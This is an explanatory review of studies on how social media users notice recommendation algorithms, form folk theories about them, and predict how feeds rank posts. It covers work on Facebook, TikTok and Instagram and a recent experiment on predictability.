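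In the voice assistant interviews, by contrast, regular users did not seem to understand the devices better than people who never used them. The youngest adults in the UK also did no better on paid search results, even though 91% of them used social media, compared with 73% of over-65s.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the variety of services people use matters more than the hours they spend online. Ofcom's 13 activities include banking, looking for jobs, watching films and signing petitions, so someone with a high count has met many different systems. Someone who has seen an advert follow them from a shop to a news site can compare the two. Gruber and colleagues likewise found that people with broader internet experience found unfamiliar devices easier to use. The American result fits less neatly because frequency mattered there too. That may be because a search engine lets people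 type a new query and see the results change at once, and few other services give such quick feedback.

Regular use may even make an algorithm harder to notice. Dogruel, Facciorusso and Stark interviewed 30 German internet users, who were generally aware of algorithms in a wide range of services and had a basic grasp of how they work. But when people felt in control of their online activity, they were less aware of the algorithms' influence. They also thought algorithms affected other people's internet use more than their own. Ofcom asked whether "some apps and sites" tailor what they show. A person could truthfully answer yes and still believe that their own feed contains only what they chose.

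## When does a person first notice an algorithm?

To learn whether people have noticed the sorting in their own feed, researchers have to ask about that feed. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues asked 40 Facebook users to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story all her friends were allowed to see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. They also asked whether the users ever missed stories they would have liked to see, and why.

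Twenty-five of the 40 were sure Sarah's story would appear. They knew they missed things, but thought this was because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. The other 15 said Facebook might filter the story out.

The researchers recruited participants around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and social position. All but one used Facebook every day. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and this sample wasn't random, so we can infer little from the 62.5% about Facebook users in general.

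A larger survey from the same year seems to contradict it, but the survey's question tests awareness less well than the Sarah question. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) reports that Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray surveyed 464 Facebook users, of whom 75% did not think they saw everything their friends posted and only 8% thought they did. Someone could say they don't see everything because they believe they scroll past some posts. The Sarah question asks what the feed contains, regardless of how much of it the user reads.

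### How fifteen people had found out

Twelve of the 15 aware participants had compared how often different friends' posts appeared. One had about 900 friends and felt that only 30 of them ever appeared. Seven had reasoned that a filter must exist because people with many friends would otherwise get more posts than they could read. Three had heard about it from other people or the news. The numbers add up to more than 15 because some people became aware in more than one way.

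Eslami and colleagues then looked for differences between the two groups, and found them in what people did on Facebook.

| | Aware (15 people) | Unaware (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits to Facebook per day | 27 | 7 |
| Had used a setting to adjust the feed | 15 | 19 |
| Ran a Facebook page or group | 7 | 0 |

All the aware participants posted stories of their own, while the unaware group included people who only read. The groups did not differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had, or what share of their friends' posts reached them. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people who hear nothing about the algorithm from outside have to engage actively with their feed, not just see it, to notice the algorithm.

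The evidence is much stronger for running a page than for using the settings. If running a page had nothing to do with awareness, the chance that all seven managers would fall among the 15 aware people would be about 1 in 2,900. For the six people who had never used a setting, the chance that all would fall among the 25 unaware people is about 1 in 22. The researchers tested seven features, so they had roughly a one in four chance of getting at least one result like that by luck. (The paper's table gives these two results the other way round, but the counts in its text settle the matter.)

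These correlations can't show that activity produces awareness. Someone who already knows that Facebook filters posts has a reason to look for the settings, and an interest in technology could lead to both the knowledge and the search. A few people who were almost constantly on the site also raised the average of 27 visits considerably. The lack of a link with membership and network size is only weak evidence that none exists, because groups of 15 and 25 are too small to reveal anything but large differences.

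### Seeing the hidden posts

The researchers had built an application called FeedVis to show participants what their feeds left out. It collected up to a week of posts from a person's friends. The left column showed all of these posts, and the right column showed only those that had appeared in the feed. Posts from the feed had a blue background in both columns, so the hidden ones stood out in white on the left. Another view grouped friends according to whether almost none, about half or nearly all of their posts had appeared in the feed.

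Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised by how long the left column was. One compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*. Eleven found that they had misjudged friends whose posts never reached them. Seven of the eleven had assumed these friends didn't post, and a few had thought the friends had left Facebook. The study's title comes from a woman who had never seen a particular friend post and had concluded that the two of them weren't close.

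Nineteen people, some of whom had already known about the filtering, were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts, especially those from family or close friends. Nine thought that Facebook should not choose for them. Yet by the end of the session, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the algorithm. Many of the hidden posts were exchanges between other people, such as birthday greetings, that they were glad to have missed.

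Participants could also rearrange the results. They moved 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", and 43% of their friends to a different group. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since there were three groups for friends and only two for posts, but participants evidently disagreed more with how the feed treated their friends than with which posts it showed.

Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. According to the paper, 83% of them said they had changed how they used Facebook, but it also mentions nine people who reported no change, which would make the figure 70%. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings, and ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for instance by liking posts more selectively. Satisfaction with the feed was the same or higher for 24 people and lower for six. The woman from the title had stopped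 using Facebook because she felt lied to.

The follow-up had no control group and relied on self-reports, and the ten people who didn't reply may have changed less. People who already knew about the algorithm reported much the same changes as the others, so learning that it existed can't fully explain those changes. FeedVis also showed participants which friends they had been missing.

### Why people blame each other for what a feed leaves out

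Suppose a friend posts in half of all weeks, and the feed leaves out her posts in four out of five of those weeks. Over 100 weeks, she posts nothing in 50 and the feed omits her posts in another 40, so the user sees nothing from her in 90. A user who doesn't know that the feed sorts posts will attribute all 90 to something about the friend. Such explanations come easily because people drifted apart long before feeds existed.

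The same mistake can hurt the person who posts. After the Facebook study, one participant felt "less snubbed" when a post got little or no response, having learned that many friends would never have received it.

*Making Sense of Algorithm* (Felaco, 2025) found people blaming each other on TikTok too. Felaco gave five short stories to 50 Italian users aged 18 to 26, who mostly watched videos and spent about two hours a day on the app. None of the stories contained the word "algorithm". Three were about recommendations. In one of these, a vet who usually watches videos on animal care is offered something else. The other two were about moderation, in which a platform blocks or limits content. In one, Antonio can't search for material on eating disorders. In the other, Andrea makes LGBTQ+ videos that follow TikTok's rules, but few people see them.

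Most participants recognised an automatic process behind the recommendations. One said that scrolling quickly past other sports led to more football recommendations. Only a small minority thought of an algorithm in response to the moderation stories. Some suspected that the content was poor, and one advised Andrea, a fictional character with a small audience, to add a joke. Because Andrea is invented, nobody can say what kept his audience small. But TikTok has limited the reach of certain users, including people with disabilities, according to 2019 reporting that Felaco cites. Most participants did not consider this possibility.

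TikTok's recommendations may be easier to notice than Facebook's filtering was in 2015, because users wonder how a stranger's video reached them but don't need an explanation for a friend's post. Felaco also points out that TikTok puts its "For You" page at the centre of the app, and that users can watch the page change as they use it. Users come across moderation only when it blocks something.

Even on TikTok, though, a feed that works well gives people little reason to think about it. Several participants said they swiped past dull videos and waited for better ones. One had found the app boring at first but now enjoyed it because its videos had come to match her tastes. Felaco suggests that this kind of appreciation makes users reflect less. A well-chosen video leaves the user with no discrepancy to explain, and the user doesn't see the videos it displaced.

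People can mistake an algorithm's work for a person's. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier research on a fitness app whose users thought a human had put together their workouts.

### Outputs that surprise

If people overlook an algorithm when it runs smoothly, they should notice it when it does something unexpected. Bucher collected examples of such moments by searching Twitter between October 2014 and June 2015 for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm. Of the 47 people she contacted, 25 agreed to answer questions by email.

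Some had seen adverts that seemed too closely matched to their lives. Jessa, a journalist in New York, had been sleeping on a leaking air mattress for weeks when an advert for air mattresses appeared in her feed. Her boyfriend had been looking at mattresses on Amazon, which may explain it, though Bucher allows that it may have been a coincidence. Someone who sees 50 adverts a day, each with a one in 1,000 chance of matching whatever they are doing, can expect a match by chance about every 20 days. Such a match can alert a person to targeting as well as a real one can, but it will also give them an exaggerated idea of what the advertiser knows.

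Other people noticed the algorithm because it made wrong assumptions about them. Kayla, a student who had been looking for a baby shower gift, was offered dating apps and pregnancy apps in the same set of suggestions. Lena, a Democrat who had moved from rural Texas to New York, got conservative posts, celebrity gossip and a suggestion that she "poke" her former boyfriend. Mistakes like these reveal that a program is making assumptions about users, because users can see that the assumptions are false. Bucher found that people generally started to notice Facebook's algorithm when it seemed to break down.

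Her sample makes that conclusion less secure. All 25 people had already tweeted about the algorithm, so they could describe what had recently drawn their attention to it, but not necessarily how they first found out. People are also more likely to tweet about an irritation than about a feed that works. Eiband and colleagues started from 45,448 app reviews and kept only those with three stars or fewer, because the favourable ones mostly just praised the app. That suits a study of problems, but research that begins with complaints will find that people notice algorithms when something goes wrong. The aware participants in the Facebook study had mostly become aware of the algorithm by comparing and reasoning, but their interviewers asked about friends' posts and not about adverts.

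One of Felaco's interviewees, a 20-year-old woman, was puzzled when TikTok censored a post in which she had shown something about her body that she considered harmless. She thought harder about how the app moderates content and began to read up on it. But surprise did not have this effect on everyone. Participants treated an odd recommendation as a routine part of using the app. Among those who read the moderation stories, only people who already saw an algorithm at work worried about its fairness, while others found fault with the creator. The stories happened to somebody else, which may have weakened the readers' surprise. Still, it seems that an unexpected result makes people look for an explanation, and they are likely to think of an algorithm only if they already have the idea.

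### Counts, other people and other services

Comparison gives people evidence of an algorithm that they can't get from looking at a single feed. For example, they can compare the figures on their posts. Michael, a musician in Bucher's study, expected the first likes within about five minutes, and if none came, he took it as a sign that Facebook was burying his post. Nora, a Canadian student, regularly compared how many likes her posts got.

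A post can get few likes because people found it dull or because few people saw it. Facebook helped people who ran pages tell the difference by also showing them how many users' feeds had contained the post. Say one post reaches 400 people and gets 20 likes, while another reaches 40 and gets two. The second has a tenth of the likes, but one person in 20 liked each post. Someone with both figures can see that the posts differed in reach, not in appeal. This is probably why all seven page managers in the Facebook study were aware of the filtering. They told the researchers that the figures had made them suspect it, and they seem to have then suspected it in their personal feeds too.

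Talking to other people can also help someone notice an algorithm. Gagrčin and colleagues cite several studies in which people discussed their feeds and discovered what was missing or different. A few of the aware Facebook users had visited friends' own pages and found posts that had never reached them. One such discovery is enough to establish that something selects the posts, though it reveals very little about how.

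For a master's thesis in Costa Rica, *Cómo el uso de varias plataformas moldea la conciencia sobre los algoritmos*, Espinoza Rojas (2022) surveyed 166 people who used both Netflix and Spotify and 92 who used only one of them. Those who used both scored slightly higher on awareness of algorithms, even after he allowed for age, sex and what people wanted from the services. Together, these factors and the number of services used accounted for only about 14% of the variation in scores.

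Interviews with 21 of these people suggest how this might happen. Users of one service tended to treat recommendations as a fixed part of the screen, while users of both speculated more about how the recommendations were produced. Juan, a 20-year-old student, first came across the word "algorithm" in connection with YouTube, when people explained to him that clicking on a video about dogs would bring up more of them. He then recognised the pattern on Spotify and Netflix and correctly suspected an algorithm there too, but wrongly decided that it must be "the same algorithm or system".

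Juan's story also shows a weakness in the survey. The survey didn't count YouTube as one of the services, so a person in the one-service group may have used half a dozen others. Part of the awareness scale measured habits, such as keeping other people off one's profile to protect the recommendations. Espinoza Rojas recruited participants partly through social media and personal contacts, and most had a degree. His result fits the British finding that people who do more kinds of things online are more aware of tailoring, but neither shows whether wider use or awareness comes first.

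### Changes and scandals

There is little evidence that changes to a platform make people notice an algorithm for the first time. Gagrčin and colleagues report that frequent users are alert to such changes and revise their folk theories in response, but those users must already have had a theory to revise. Felaco cites a study of the hashtag #RIPTwitter, which people used to object to an algorithmic change on Twitter. People must have heard of an algorithm to protest against it by name, so the news may have alerted them before the change itself did.

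News reports can make people aware of sorting they would not otherwise have noticed. Rachel, another journalist in Bucher's study, learned about Facebook's algorithm from an article in *The Washington Post* and then began to watch her feed for signs of it. When an old schoolfriend liked one of her posts, she realised she had forgotten the friend was on Facebook.

People whose own feeds have given them no trouble can also learn of someone else's bad experience through news reports. In December 2014, Facebook's automatic "year in review" showed a man named Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. The story was widely reported. Albert, who worked in advertising, took it as proof that algorithms are "just machines", and a Canadian named Richard left Facebook over it.

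Gagrčin and colleagues link the growth of research on algorithms since 2018 to public concern after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The works they reviewed suggest that public awareness has grown too, partly because of news coverage, but they found no studies that followed the same people over time. Accounts of how people first noticed an algorithm therefore depend on memory, and people probably remember a startling advert or a scandal better than a suspicion that grew slowly.

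Scandals can also leave people with the wrong explanation. Like the people in Ofcom's interviews, some of Felaco's participants suspected that their phones were listening to them, but they believed that humans were doing the listening. Felaco links this belief to media coverage of privacy scandals and to the opacity of the algorithms. These users had noticed that their videos were personalised, but they had not become aware of an algorithm because they attributed the personalisation to human eavesdroppers.

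## How do people work out what the algorithm does?

People who know that a program sorts their feed still have to guess how it does so. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) reports the guesses of 40 Facebook users, whom the researchers interviewed before, during and after showing them FeedVis, the display of what their feeds left out. The researchers grouped the guesses into ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* gives an example of each, here in paraphrase:

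| Folk theory | What a user who holds it thinks |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more I interact with someone, the more I see of their posts. |
| Global popularity | The more likes and comments a post gets, the more people see it. |
| Control panel | I don't see certain things because I have hidden things like them. |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a photo or video. |
| Original content | My own photo travels further than one I reshare. |
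| Narcissus | I see more from people who belong to the same groups as me. |
| Loud and quiet friends | Facebook can't show everything from people who post constantly, or they would bury everyone else. |
| Fresh blood | I see more from people I have only just added as friends. |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook knows all about me, including my politics. |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some of each friend's posts by chance. |

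Several of these theories can be true at once. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions would make both the personal engagement and global popularity theories look right, because the prediction draws on the user's own habits and on other people's. Facebook kept the details secret, so the researchers couldn't check whether each theory was right.

The theories shaped what people planned to do. One participant liked posts and then hid them, to show approval without getting more on the subject. If Facebook counts both actions, the like would bring more such posts and the hiding would bring fewer. When asked how they would change their feeds, participants used only the personal engagement and control panel theories. This makes sense, because a viewer can comment more or change a setting but can do nothing about randomness. Eight of the 40 could think of no way to change their feeds.

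FeedVis showed participants which posts were missing from their feeds, and they could quickly develop theories about the algorithm. But it didn't show why the posts were missing. Someone who saw that all of an old friend's posts were hidden could attribute this to a lack of comments, the friend's posts being unpopular, or chance.

Rader and Gray sorted the written answers to their Facebook survey by how people explained missing posts. Some people pointed to friends' privacy settings, some to their own choices about whom to follow, some to not reading far enough, and others to a program. Each belief suggests a different remedy, such as asking the friend or scrolling further. The remedies people try then become data for the algorithm, so even a mistaken belief can change the feed.

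Some people think of the algorithm as an image rather than a set of rules. For *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, then used two more samples of about 1,500 each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people called their feeds a "dopamine slot machine" and a "runaway train". These images reveal more about how much control people expect to have than about what they think the program measures.

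### Where people get their evidence

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) asked 28 people aged 19 to 25, from in and around an American university, what determined who saw their posts on Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The interviewers wrote each factor a person mentioned on a card, and the person arranged the cards to show how the platform worked. Most participants (89%) drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half of all participants combined this with outside sources, such as friends and magazines.

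One participant's brother liked pictures of cats but kept getting wrestling videos on Instagram. The participant traced these to an old like on a post that included the wrestler John Cena. An exchange student from Singapore decided that Instagram ignored location, because it didn't rank posts by friends in the United States above those by friends back home. The test was sensible, but Instagram could have given nearby friends a small boost that the student's closer ties to friends in Singapore outweighed.

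Another participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected Facebook's feed, and felt sure once a boyfriend agreed. The boyfriend had got the idea from a Reddit post, so his agreement was only as reliable as that post, whose writer may also have been guessing.

The participants who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, while those who relied only on outside sources were all below average. But judging by the percentages, the outside-only group had only about three people, so this is weak evidence about users in general.

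To test how firmly people held their theories, the interviewers offered them more cards with factors from earlier research. The researchers judged 61% of the theories malleable and 29% rigid, and couldn't classify the rest. One person tripled the number of factors in their model, while another rejected every new card. People with rigid theories tended to trust their own observations and had few outside influences. Some participants may have accepted cards without learning anything, just because the interviewers told them that people often mentioned these factors.

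### The learning cycle, and a feed full of weddings

Gagrčin and colleagues suggest that people learn about algorithms through the cycle that the educational theorist David Kolb used to describe learning from experience. A person has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general conclusion and tests it. The test leads to a new experience, and the cycle starts again.

Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they couldn't get rid of. One participant, who watched for 90 to 120 minutes a day, for a time saw only videos about marriage. They began to reflect on this experience when it occurred to them that nobody they knew was about to get married, so there was no obvious reason for the videos to appear.

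This person had two general ideas about why unwanted videos appear. TikTok might give far too much weight to a single search, or it might count a video left looping on an unattended phone as one the user liked. Neither idea suggested how to reverse the effect, so in the experiment the person instead gave TikTok a list of words to filter out, including "marriage", "engaged", "wedding" and "bridesmaids". Videos with those words disappeared, but similar videos kept coming with different hashtags.

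This person learned from the experiment that the filter blocks words, not subjects, which is correct functional knowledge of a feed control. They did not learn why the videos had appeared in their feed.

Many people don't reflect on the algorithm enough to form a theory they could test. Gagrčin and colleagues note that people mostly scroll with shallow attention and think about the algorithm only when a recommendation irritates them. One of the TikTok users immediately recognised a certain style of viral clip and swiped it away, but had no explanation for it beyond its popularity.

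Others had a theory but got misleading feedback. One man blocked a creator, who then reappeared on his page. He could easily have decided that blocking didn't work, but he found out that the creator had several accounts. People who unfollowed accounts expected TikTok to take a while to respond. That expectation is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, because they can always blame a lack of results on delay.

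Nine of the 14 interviewees scrolled past unwanted videos as fast as possible, more than twice as many as used any other tactic. Vera and Ghosh cite a 2022 audit that gives some support to the theory behind this tactic. Boeker and Urman ran automated TikTok accounts and found that follows, likes and how much of a video an account watched had the strongest influence on its recommendations. Even so, many of the interviewees had little success, which Vera and Ghosh call "algorithmic persistence". They had recruited people who were trying to avoid particular videos, so the study can't show how often such efforts fail. They recommend a further audit to check whether the persistence is real.

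Milton and colleagues describe a similar breakdown, which they call entanglement. In 2024 they held workshops with 21 social media users who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants couldn't clearly connect what they did on a platform with what then appeared in their feeds, or with how it made them feel. Following the design theorist Donald Norman, the researchers separate people's difficulty in telling the system what they want from their difficulty in working out what it did in response. A clearer button would help only with the first difficulty.

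### Why several theories fit the same feed

Because so much else can change between two visits to a feed, the difference a user sees after trying something is a sum:

change in the feed = effect of the user's action + change in the program + change in what people post + change in other users' reactions + chance

Users see only the combined result of what the algorithm does and what other people do. One participant in DeVito (2021), *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, had noticed fewer reactions and comments than five years earlier and wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Either could explain the drop. A University of Michigan project, *Understanding and Designing for User Expectations of Algorithmic Media*, starts from the same problem, that people who suspect an algorithm is at work have no way to verify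 it.

Chance alone can make a useless tactic look good. Suppose each video TikTok offers a user has a one-in-five chance of being about weddings, and the user watches 50 videos a day. The user will see ten wedding videos a day on average, but 14 or more on about one day in nine. If the user presses "Not interested" only on those days, the number will fall to about ten the next day, on average, even if the button does nothing. A button that works can also look useless if, for example, it cuts wedding videos by a third just as the supply rises by half, because the user will still see about ten a day.

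This problem partly explains the appeal of the belief that phones listen to conversations, which came up in Ofcom's and Felaco's interviews. Suppose two friends talk about tents, and the next day one of them sees an advert for tents. The advert could come from someone's search or from coincidence, as could the air mattress advert in Bucher's study. People tend to talk about things they are already looking up, so conversations and matching adverts will often occur together even if no phone is listening. A better test would be to pick two unfamiliar products at random, talk about only one of them, and count the adverts for each. The interviews don't show how common the belief is.

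A comparison like this is the best way to solve the problem, and one of DeVito's participants organised one. Ten friends chose five other friends, five pages and five groups that they all had in common. Three of the ten reacted to posts from these sources only with "like", three only with "love", three as they normally would, and one not at all. They recorded how often the sources appeared in their feeds and concluded that "love" brought more posts.

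Because the friends did this at the same time, a change in Facebook's program or in the supply of posts should have affected all of them. Their comparison is therefore far better evidence than one person watching one feed. But each group had only three people, with different histories on Facebook. Even if reactions made no difference, the "love" group had about a one in three chance of coming first among the three groups.

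### How theories change when the platform does

DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ people in the United States for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. They filled in weekly exercises, drew pictures of how a platform delivered their posts and gave a final interview. DeVito chose this group because being seen by the wrong audience can have serious consequences for them, so they have reason to think about who sees what. They may therefore be more alert than most users.

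Everyone knew that an algorithm was at work, but their theories differed in complexity. DeVito distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the person believes |
|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Some system on the platform makes decisions. |
| Causal powers | The system picks what appears in my feed. |
| Mechanistic fragments | It considers likes, the time of posting and how close I am to the person. |
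| Mechanistic ordering | It first keeps posts by close friends, then ranks those mainly by how often I comment. |

DeVito calls people on the lower two levels functional theorists and those on the upper two structural theorists. The levels describe how elaborate a theory is, not whether it is right. Someone with a detailed but false theory would rank above someone who correctly believes only that the system picks posts.

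People have to notice a change before they can revise a theory. All but three participants reported some change in how an algorithm behaved, but only about a third of these reports mentioned an algorithm or system directly. One person, for example, noticed that Twitter now showed older tweets at the top, and attributed this to a new feature. Changes to buttons and layout were easier to notice. When DeVito asked specifically about algorithmic changes, nearly half of the answers described changes to features. DeVito counted any change that people perceived, whether or not it had happened, so some participants may have revised a correct theory unnecessarily.

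People then decided whether learning the new arrangement was worth the effort. One person gave each change an hour at most. Their decision depended largely on what DeVito calls platform spirit, the user's idea of what the platform is and what it is for. People usually tried to adapt if a change fitted that idea, but otherwise they tended to leave, or to use the platform less if they couldn't do without it. One participant left Tumblr when it banned adult content, because they had used it to explore their identity.

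Functional theorists who stayed on Facebook mostly waited, watched and made small changes to their settings or posts. Structural theorists asked more people, read more and tried out changes aimed at the algorithm itself. A few did so even when they thought Facebook had betrayed its purpose. One believed Facebook now favoured the friends people interacted with most, so to counteract this they looked up neglected friends and liked many of their old posts.

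DeVito concludes that education should help people move from functional to structural theories. People with structural theories did report more success in adapting, but this may be because people with more skill or interest both build better theories and adapt more easily. Vera and Ghosh also suggest that a more sophisticated theory may not help users control a feed that doesn't respond to what they do.

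### When a wrong theory is good enough

There is little evidence on how often folk theories are wrong. Zarouali and co-authors, as cited by Gagrčin and colleagues, found that men, younger users and people with more education are less likely to hold misconceptions about algorithms. The age difference doesn't hold for every belief, since the youngest adults in Ofcom's survey were the worst at explaining why sponsored search results come first. The low scores on the German knowledge test suggest that errors or gaps in knowledge are common, at least about general facts.

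A theory can be useful without being right. In 1986 the anthropologist Willett Kempton described two folk theories of home thermostats. Some people thought of a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is closer to the truth. Others thought of it as a valve, like a tap, that lets out more heat the further you turn it. According to Quartz, people with the valve theory sometimes got better results, including lower energy use.

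DeVito and colleagues describe an Instagram user, a student who had recently come from India and wanted friends at home to see photos of life in America. Few people responded to the photos. The student noticed that search results depended on hashtags, concluded that hashtags were the main factor in who saw a post, and began using them. The photos then got more attention, including from the intended audience. The theory served the student's purpose, whether or not hashtags mattered that much.

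Kelley Cotter, whose work Gagrčin and colleagues review, calls such understanding practical knowledge in a 2024 study of BreadTube, a loose community of left-wing YouTube creators. On this view, knowing how to get something done with an algorithm counts as knowledge, and technical accuracy isn't the only standard for judging it. This is a fair objection to tests that cover only how a system works internally. The view applies less well when people never find out whether their method worked.

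Practical knowledge can also become outdated without warning. DeVito imagines a woman who hides her sexuality from her family but depends on a local queer group on Facebook. She fills her posts to the group with keywords she thinks will keep them out of her relatives' feeds. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something. The student with the hashtags would lose only some attention if Instagram did the same, but this woman's family could find out about her sexuality. How accurate a person's theory needs to be depends on what happens if it fails. The baseline of facts that Gagrčin and colleagues propose would offer some protection, because people who learn only from their own feeds may keep adapting to false impressions.

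### Creators and gig workers

People who earn money through an algorithm have more reason to study it. According to Gagrčin and colleagues, creators watch their metrics closely, try to deduce the rules from the results, and run A/B tests, which compare two versions of something. DeVito cites research on Instagram influencers who work together to identify changes to the feed, and on Airbnb hosts who use forums and official documentation to adjust their listings.

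Creators have better evidence than viewers, who see only their own feed and get no figures. A creator who publishes 60 videos can put hashtags on 30 of them, chosen at random, and compare how many people each set reached. Creators can also compare results with others in the same trade, which helps them distinguish a change that affects everyone from a bad week for one person.

Shared tips can mislead because people pass on their successes more readily than their failures. If 1,000 creators each try a useless trick on one video, and one video in 100 becomes popular by luck, about ten of them will have a success story to tell. Some people also make a living from advice on how algorithms work, a genre that researchers call algorithmic lore, and they have little reason to mention the failures. The platform could say whether the trick works, but it isn't obliged to. Eslami and Karahalios note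 in *Investigating Users' Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It* (2017) that what people think they know about an algorithm can affect their behaviour whether or not it is correct. One of their examples is the belief that Facebook ranked posts with commercial keywords higher.

It is also unclear whether knowing about algorithms helps creators succeed. Gagrčin and colleagues point out that people with more money or status may find it easier both to learn about algorithms and to get noticed.

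Gig workers have as much reason as creators to learn how the algorithm works, but experiments can be riskier for them. A creator whose test fails has a video that few people watch, while a driver or freelancer may lose income or receive a penalty. Some delivery couriers get around this by sharing orders with one another, or by ignoring the app's calculations and relying on their own experience. E. L. Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021), whose study Gagrčin and colleagues summarise, found that freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork were more cautious and avoided in advance whatever they feared the algorithm would penalise, but workers who always do this can't learn whether the penalty exists.

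## When can users predict an algorithm correctly?

People can sometimes predict what an algorithm will do without being able to explain how it works. A large language model contains hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than anyone could follow. But if a feed used such a model to put political posts at the top, most users could guess whether a post would appear there, because they can recognize political posts themselves.

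*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, by Lindsay Popowski and colleagues, proposes that users predict an algorithm correctly if and only if the idea behind it is available, compact and aligned. Under this theory, the complexity of the program doesn't matter.

### Recognising, representing, applying

The theory starts from older research on how people build mental models. People recognise what a system responds to, form a working idea of it, and use that idea to predict what the system will do. When a prediction fails, they start again. Popowski and colleagues derive one condition from each stage.

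Users can only recognise what an algorithm responds to if they think of it. An idea is available if it comes to mind easily, a notion borrowed from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Likes are available because every post displays a count of them, whereas few users would think of how many bananas a post's author ate that day. Availability also depends on the setting. Few people looking at a feed of political posts would suspect that it ranks posts by how much they mention sport.

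To represent the algorithm, users need a compact idea, meaning one that lets them hold its rule in mind as one thing. Chess experts can rebuild a board after a brief look because they see familiar groups of pieces where a novice sees separate ones. Similarly, many users can group likes, replies and reposts as "engagement". If the algorithm's rule also includes political balance and advertising income, no single idea covers all of these factors.

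Users can predict an algorithm correctly only if they get the same results as the algorithm when they apply the same idea. An algorithm that meets this condition is aligned, in a sense unrelated to whether an AI shares human values. A user and a program may both rank posts by how funny they are and still produce different rankings. An inaccurate program also fails this condition, even if everyone agrees on what it is supposed to detect.

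A program that accurately tells cats from dogs in photographs meets all three conditions. One that tells American crows from common ravens relies on an idea that isn't available to most people. A program that flags ten unrelated dog breeds isn't compact, and one that often mistakes cats for dogs isn't aligned.

Half of the "if and only if" is close to true by definition, because someone who has found the right idea, can hold it in mind and applies it just as the algorithm does will predict correctly. The riskier claims, which an experiment can prove wrong, are that prediction fails when any one of these conditions is not met, and that a designer can tell in advance which algorithms meet all three.

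### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Popowski and colleagues published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. They recruited 1,250 people online in the United States and assigned about 50 to each of 25 rankings. Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with the text, date and usual engagement counts, and had to work out how an unnamed algorithm had ordered the posts.

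Participants studied the feed for at least a minute. It began with 12 posts, six that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and participants could add more. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, picking the post in each pair that they thought the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback. Guessing would give a score of about 50%.

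People correctly predicted the five rankings that met all three conditions 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the other 20. The least predictable of the five scored 79.6%, while the most predictable of the other 20 scored 61.6%. The chance of picking exactly the five most predictable rankings at random from the 25 is 1 in 53,130.

| What the feed ranked by | Available | Compact | Aligned | Correct predictions |
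|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest of all |
| Extreme toxicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 80% or more |
| Largest share of commas in the punctuation | No | Yes | Yes | About 60% at most |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes | About 60% at most |
| Most likes, with random noise | Yes | Yes | No | Just over 60% |

The contrast between toxicity and commas is the best evidence that an algorithm's complexity doesn't determine whether users can predict it correctly. A deep-learning model scored the posts for toxicity, while a few lines of code can count commas. But readers notice an abusive post at once and rarely think about the commas in a feed.

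The result for noisy likes is harder to interpret. The researchers made this ranking by swapping some posts at random, so even a person who understood it perfectly would get some pairs wrong. If the noise reversed one pair in four, for example, the best possible score would be 75%. A low score therefore doesn't show that people failed to find the rule. But the noise did lead some people to abandon the right idea. One participant, whose feed ranked factual posts first with added noise, considered "news versus opinion" and then gave up on it.

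### What the regression says

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each condition, and each combination of conditions, changes the odds of a correct answer. Let A, C and L equal 1 if the algorithm is available, compact and aligned respectively, and 0 if it is not. Leaving out a small adjustment for the website that people came from, the result is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.069 + 0.044A + 0.177C + 0.394L + 0.166AC − 0.233AL − 0.182CL + 1.826ACL

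As in the Rasch model, p is the chance of a correct answer. The last term counts only when all three conditions hold, and it is the only one of the seven that is statistically significant. Adding up the terms that apply gives these predictions:

| Conditions that hold | Sum | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | 48% |
| Available and aligned | 0.14 | 53% |
| Available and compact | 0.32 | 58% |
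| Compact and aligned | 0.32 | 58% |
| All three | 2.12 | 89% |

Meeting two conditions is hardly better than meeting none, as the theory predicts. The 89% is higher than the plain average of 85%, probably because the regression describes a typical participant, while the average includes people who did much worse.

The paper gives an odds ratio of 6.2 for meeting all three conditions rather than none, but that figure mistakenly uses only the last term (e to the power of 1.826). The full comparison uses all seven terms, which add up to 2.19, so the odds of a correct answer are about nine times as high when all three conditions are met as when none are.

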